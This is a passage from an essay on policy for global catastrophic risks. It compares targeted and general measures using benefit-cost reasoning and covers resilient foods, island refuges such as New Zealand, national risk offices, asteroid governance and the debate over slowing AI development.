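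Neglect matters less when one threat is far larger than the rest. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 per year and the second largest is 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the largest by 10% then does more good than halving all the others. The gaps between Ord's estimates are smaller. On his figures, a 10% cut in the risk from AI would remove one percentage point of existential risk, about six times as much as halving the risks from nuclear war, environmental damage and all natural hazards combined. But halving the risk from engineered pandemics would remove more, at 1.7 points.

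Governments more often use benefit-cost analysis, which expresses benefits in money. In 2007 Jason Matheny estimated that halving the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century would be worth far more than it cost. Reinhard Mechler found in a 2016 review that preventive measures against ordinary disasters typically return about four dollars for every dollar spent. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard benefit-cost analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

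Such an argument can succeed without counting future generations. Suppose a country of 100 million people will pay $5 million to prevent one death. A measure that lowers the chance of a disaster killing everyone by 1 in 100,000 prevents 1,000 deaths on average, so it is worth up to $5 billion. Thorstad's doubts about the value of later centuries don't affect this calculation. But the calculation gives extinction no special importance, because lowering the chance of a disaster killing a tenth of the population by 1 in 10,000 is worth the same amount.

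Once analysts include later generations, the discount rate largely determines which interventions they favour. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts about a nineteenth as much as a death today, and a death in 500 years counts less than a millionth as much. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* starts from a rate of zero and finds large benefits from halving all human-made risk for a century. According to its literature review, most economic models still treat hazards as independent, so they leave out the benefits of fixing a weakness that several hazards share.

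### Looking for weak points

The researchers who divided risk into hazards, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk want others to search for leverage points, places where a small change in a system has a large effect. Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, listed twelve kinds in 1999. The shallow ones, such as taxes and standards, adjust a system without changing how it works. The deep ones include a system's rules, its goals and the beliefs of the people in it.

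*Appraising cascading systemic risks, 'watchpoints', and interventions* (Oliver, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) shows how one policy can involve changes at several depths. A government that wants to stop disease spreading between farms can set standards for moving livestock, which is a shallow change. The standards work better if farms share their records, a regulator acts on those records, and farmers accept the cost. Deep changes can affect far more of a system, but they are often harder to make, and Meadows described the order of her list of leverage points as tentative. An intervention's depth is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of its costs and benefits.

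Systems researchers also recommend response diversity, such as growing several unrelated staple crops. This lowers output in normal years, because farmers plant less of their most productive crop.

Oliver and colleagues applied this approach to air pollution, disease and food insecurity in Britain. With 36 outside experts, they mapped 39 chains of events that could damage health. They then listed 681 interventions and "watchpoints", which are data that would show whether a chain had started. Of the 49 interventions against disease that the experts assessed, 34 would also improve food security, and nine would improve air quality. The experts found very few cases in which reducing one risk clearly increased another, though many results depended on the circumstances.

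This supports the idea that different risks share weak points, but the evidence is expert opinion about fairly ordinary risks in one country. The exercise also shows that the systems method can lack focus. It produced hundreds of suggestions, more than any minister could act on, and the experts' scores did not measure how much harm each one would prevent per pound. Many of the suggestions involved raising awareness, which Oliver and colleagues warn may achieve little if institutions make it hard for people to act on what they learn.

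### A choice between two measures

Suppose a government can afford either a targeted measure that halves the risk of existential catastrophe from one threat or a general measure, such as better emergency planning, that cuts the risk from every threat by 20%. The figures in this table are invented, and the risks are small enough to add together.

| Source of risk this century | No action | Halve threat A | Halve threat B | General measure | General measure that fails against A |
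|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 3.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Threat B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| All other threats | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Total | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% |

The general measure, which cuts total risk by 20%, is better than halving threat B but worse than halving threat A. Halving a threat cuts total risk by half of that threat's share, so it is better than the general measure only if the threat makes up more than 40% of the total. A makes up 60% and B makes up 20%.

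If the general measure does nothing against A, it does slightly less good than halving B. To match halving A, it would have to cut all the other risks by 75%, compared with 30% if it also worked against A. A rapid AI takeover might be such a threat, since food stocks and competent local government may not stop it. On Ord's estimates, a general measure that did nothing against AI would have to cut every other risk by about 56% to do as much good as halving the risk from AI.

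The ranking also depends on how much each measure can achieve with the same money. If work on A were already so well funded that the budget would reduce A by only 10%, spending it there would remove 0.3 points, less than any other option in the table.

General measures have an advantage against threats nobody has identified, because no targeted programme can address them. Ord attributes more than a sixth of existential risk to unforeseen human-made dangers. The effects of general and targeted measures also partly overlap. Once the government has halved A, the fully effective general measure removes 0.7 points instead of 1.0, because less risk remains.

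### Food without sunlight

Resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight, are the best-studied measure between these extremes. People could grow mushrooms on wood, make protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, farm seaweed, or convert paper mills to produce sugar. One programme would therefore help after any disaster that reduces sunlight, from a nuclear war to a huge volcanic eruption.

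*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares resilient foods with AI safety. Its model repeatedly draws each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range and records which option does better. In a version based partly on a survey of researchers, resilient foods were more cost-effective than AI safety with about 84% confidence, even for the 100-millionth dollar spent on them.

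Outperforming AI safety in most comparisons doesn't necessarily mean that resilient foods do more good on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resilient foods always produce two units of benefit per dollar, while AI safety produces one unit 84% of the time and 20 units the rest of the time. Resilient foods do better in 84% of the comparisons, but AI safety produces twice as much benefit on average. Two of the study's researchers worked for ALLFED, a charity that promotes resilient foods. The study also predates most of the recent progress in AI. If AI has become more dangerous since then, work on AI safety may prevent more harm, and surviving a nuclear winter is worth somewhat less because survivors would face a greater danger later.

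In a companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues found with 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparing for the loss of electricity and industry would be more cost-effective than spending it on AI safety. They still concluded that AI safety was more important and deserved more money in total. Both conclusions can hold because the first few million dollars spent on a neglected problem can do more good than the next few million spent on a larger one.

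*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that low-cost resilient foods could provide adequate diets even in the most extreme food catastrophes. But this finding assumes that people respond effectively and increase production quickly. After a nuclear war, governments would have to find engineers, move materials and share food while their own citizens were hungry. A government could test part of this assumption now by paying one paper mill to switch to making sugar and timing the conversion.

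### Island refuges and New Zealand's diesel

If the whole world can't prepare, a few places might still preserve an industrial society. The public health researchers Boyd and Wilson rated islands by how well they could cope with a sudden loss of sunlight and found that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland had the best prospects. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow plenty of food but lack the factories to maintain an industrial society without trade.

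New Zealand has surplus food, but its farms run on imported fuel. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* identifies wheat as the best single frost-resistant crop for the country in a nuclear winter, though growing it currently requires imported diesel, fertiliser and pesticides. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022. In later work, Boyd, Wilson and others estimated that stored diesel would last weeks if used normally and months under strict rationing. They also found that a fairly small area of oilseed could supply enough biodiesel to grow and transport the wheat.

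When Ord asked advocates of complex models for important results, one reader cited New Zealand's dependence on fuel. It is a good example because anyone who starts with a list of hazards might never consider the fuel that tractors need. A survival-focused analyst can use the finding just as well, though, to estimate how many people would live through a nuclear winter. Boyd and Wilson want New Zealand's plans to cover nuclear war, huge volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics, which a draft government briefing on resilience left out.

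Islands also did well against COVID-19, with about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not in other places. A refuge doesn't have to be an island, though. Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams estimated that China had 1,358 cases per 100,000 people between March 2020 and January 2022, compared with 98,556 in the United States, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). Western Australia, which shares a land border with the rest of the country, officially recorded 49 per 100,000. Infections spread rapidly in China after it dropped its controls in December 2022, so a refuge from a deadlier disease would have to keep its borders closed until it had a vaccine or treatment.

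The value of a refuge depends heavily on which outcomes matter. New Zealand has about five million people, so saving all of them would barely change the death toll of a catastrophe that killed billions. But if everyone else died, their survival would prevent extinction. If hundreds of other groups were likely to survive, as Rodriguez expects, one more group would add little protection against extinction, although an intact industrial society could still speed up recovery.

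### Advice from 152 documents

*No Place to Hide?*, the 2026 review by Florian Jehn, Boyd and six colleagues, draws on 152 documents about resilience to global catastrophes. It separates factors that a country can't change, such as being in the Southern Hemisphere, from those it can. Good government, low corruption, low inequality and social trust appeared in the literature on every type of catastrophe it covers, and they tend to reinforce one another. Decentralisation was almost as widely useful, though it can make a coordinated response harder.

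The review is a better guide to what researchers recommend than to how well the recommendations work. Jehn and colleagues included any factor that at least one document linked to resilience, whether based on data, a model or theory. Much of the direct evidence comes from COVID-19, which was far milder than the catastrophes they had in mind. They also acknowledge that Australia and New Zealand appear so often partly because a small group of researchers has focused on them.

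Some measures would protect people from one danger while exposing them to another. Eating less meat reduces environmental damage, but farmers then grow less animal feed, which people could eat in an emergency. Wind and solar power limit warming but produce less electricity when soot or ash dims the Sun. Either policy can still be worthwhile, since a country can also keep grain stocks and backup generators. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* describes a real case from rice farming in Nepal and Spain, where preparing for fairly predictable problems left farmers more vulnerable to slower, long-term changes.

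Jehn concludes in a summary of the review that prevention is always preferable to resilience. This is true if both cost the same and work equally well, but on a fixed budget a cheap food reserve may save more people than an expensive attempt to make nuclear war slightly less likely.

### Risk offices and international rules

Several groups want each government to make one office responsible for extreme risks. Boyd and Wilson suggest a parliamentary commissioner, while other systems researchers propose central offices that assess all the risks together and plan responses with the public. Such an office could notice, for example, that the health ministry's pandemic plan relied on the same lorries as the food ministry's famine plan. However, its staff could also favour the hazards they already understood.

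Existing offices show that governments can do this work, but they don't show how much it reduces risk. In 2022, the United States Congress required a federal assessment of global catastrophic risks, and RAND published one in 2024. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency goes further by keeping stocks of grain, fuel and medical goods. It opened its stores of protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but its director resigned after the agency hurriedly bought masks that were unsuitable for hospitals.

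The best international arrangements are those for asteroids. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, in *A system under stress*, note that a coordinated response begins once the chance of an impact passes 1%. This happened in early 2025, when the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth briefly rose to about 3%. Further observations then practically ruled out an impact. Mineur and colleagues criticise the lack of a comparable system for tipping points such as a collapse of the Atlantic's main circulation. They support reforming the UN Charter and point to proposals for a UN commissioner for future generations.

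The asteroid system works partly because its task is narrow and hardly anyone profits from an impact. Astronomers can calculate an orbit and agree on a threshold. A body that tried to govern AI, fossil fuels and nuclear weapons would have to restrain powerful governments and companies, so success with asteroids is weak evidence that such a body would work.

### How good intentions go wrong

Targeted programmes can leave a cause shared by several risks untouched. For example, a new treaty might ban one dangerous pathogen while laboratories remain poorly run and governments continue to distrust one another, so the next pathogen would require another treaty.

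Targeted programmes can also create danger directly. In 2012, two teams published experiments in which they made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to help people prepare for a pandemic, but critics feared that a laboratory might release such a virus by accident or that terrorists might copy the work. In 1994, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised a similar concern about asteroid defence. A country that could push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it, and many more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it.

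A small foundation might prefer a neglected project to a generally beneficial one, because broad programmes may already receive too much money for a small donor to make a difference. The world spends roughly $5 trillion a year on education, so another $100 million would increase the total by 0.002%. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites an estimate that spending on catastrophic AI risk was only about $50 million in 2020, which the same $100 million would have tripled. If each doubling of spending on a problem reduced existential risk by a fixed amount, doubling education spending would have to reduce it about 55,000 times as much as doubling AI risk spending for education to be the better choice. This comparison may overstate the advantage of funding AI safety, which has attracted more money since 2020, and a government can reform a school system without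 paying for all of it again.

Broad work is also hard to evaluate. If a country improves its civil service and suffers no catastrophe for twenty years, nobody can tell whether the reform helped. Smaller shocks offer some evidence, since a better government should feed more people after an ordinary flood, but a government that handles floods well may still fail in a nuclear winter.

Len Fisher and Anders Sandberg argued in 2022 that any system for governing a complex world becomes part of that complexity and might make things worse. For example, before 2008, international financial rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated mortgage securities than against the mortgages themselves. The rules were meant to make individual banks safer, but they encouraged many banks to own the same assets, which then lost value together. Regulators can reduce this risk by trying a rule in a few places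 first and keeping it easy to reverse. But a small trial may miss the most serious side effect if that effect appears only when everyone follows the rule.

### Where the approaches agree, and the dispute about speed

Despite these disagreements, both approaches support some of the same interventions. Food reserves, backup communications, early detection of new diseases and tested emergency plans would help in several catastrophes, and most would also be useful in ordinary disasters. They work best as part of defence in depth, since none would stop every threat. Systems researchers can support them because they strengthen the whole society, and survival-focused analysts can support them if they reduce existential risk more per dollar than the alternatives do.

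Researchers disagree more about whether to speed up or slow down technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model can support speeding it up, while Cremer and Kemp deny that dangerous technologies are inevitable. The disagreement isn't strictly between the two approaches, because many survival-focused researchers want to slow AI in particular.

Resilience research also suggests that growth has mixed effects. Richer countries generally coped better with COVID-19, and a large industrial base gives people more factories to convert in an emergency. But the digital systems that come with wealth add new weaknesses. After Russian cyberattacks disrupted Ukraine's electricity grid, engineers could restore power partly because the old equipment still had manual controls, which more modern grids often lack.

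In Ord's estimates, the threats other than AI add up to about 9% per century, or roughly 0.09% a year. Suppose that safe AI would remove those threats as soon as it arrived, an assumption that strongly favours speed. Delaying it by five years would then add about 0.45 percentage points of risk. The delay would still increase humanity's chance of survival if developers used the time to reduce the risk from AI from Ord's estimate of 10% to below about 9.5%.

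That is a modest improvement to require from five years' work, so the case for a delay is strong if every leading developer takes part and uses the time well. If only the careful developers stop, a less careful competitor may build the system first, and the delay could raise the risk from AI. Governments can make a shared delay easier to enforce by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Systems researchers consider access to computing power a leverage point, although controlling it addresses only one threat.
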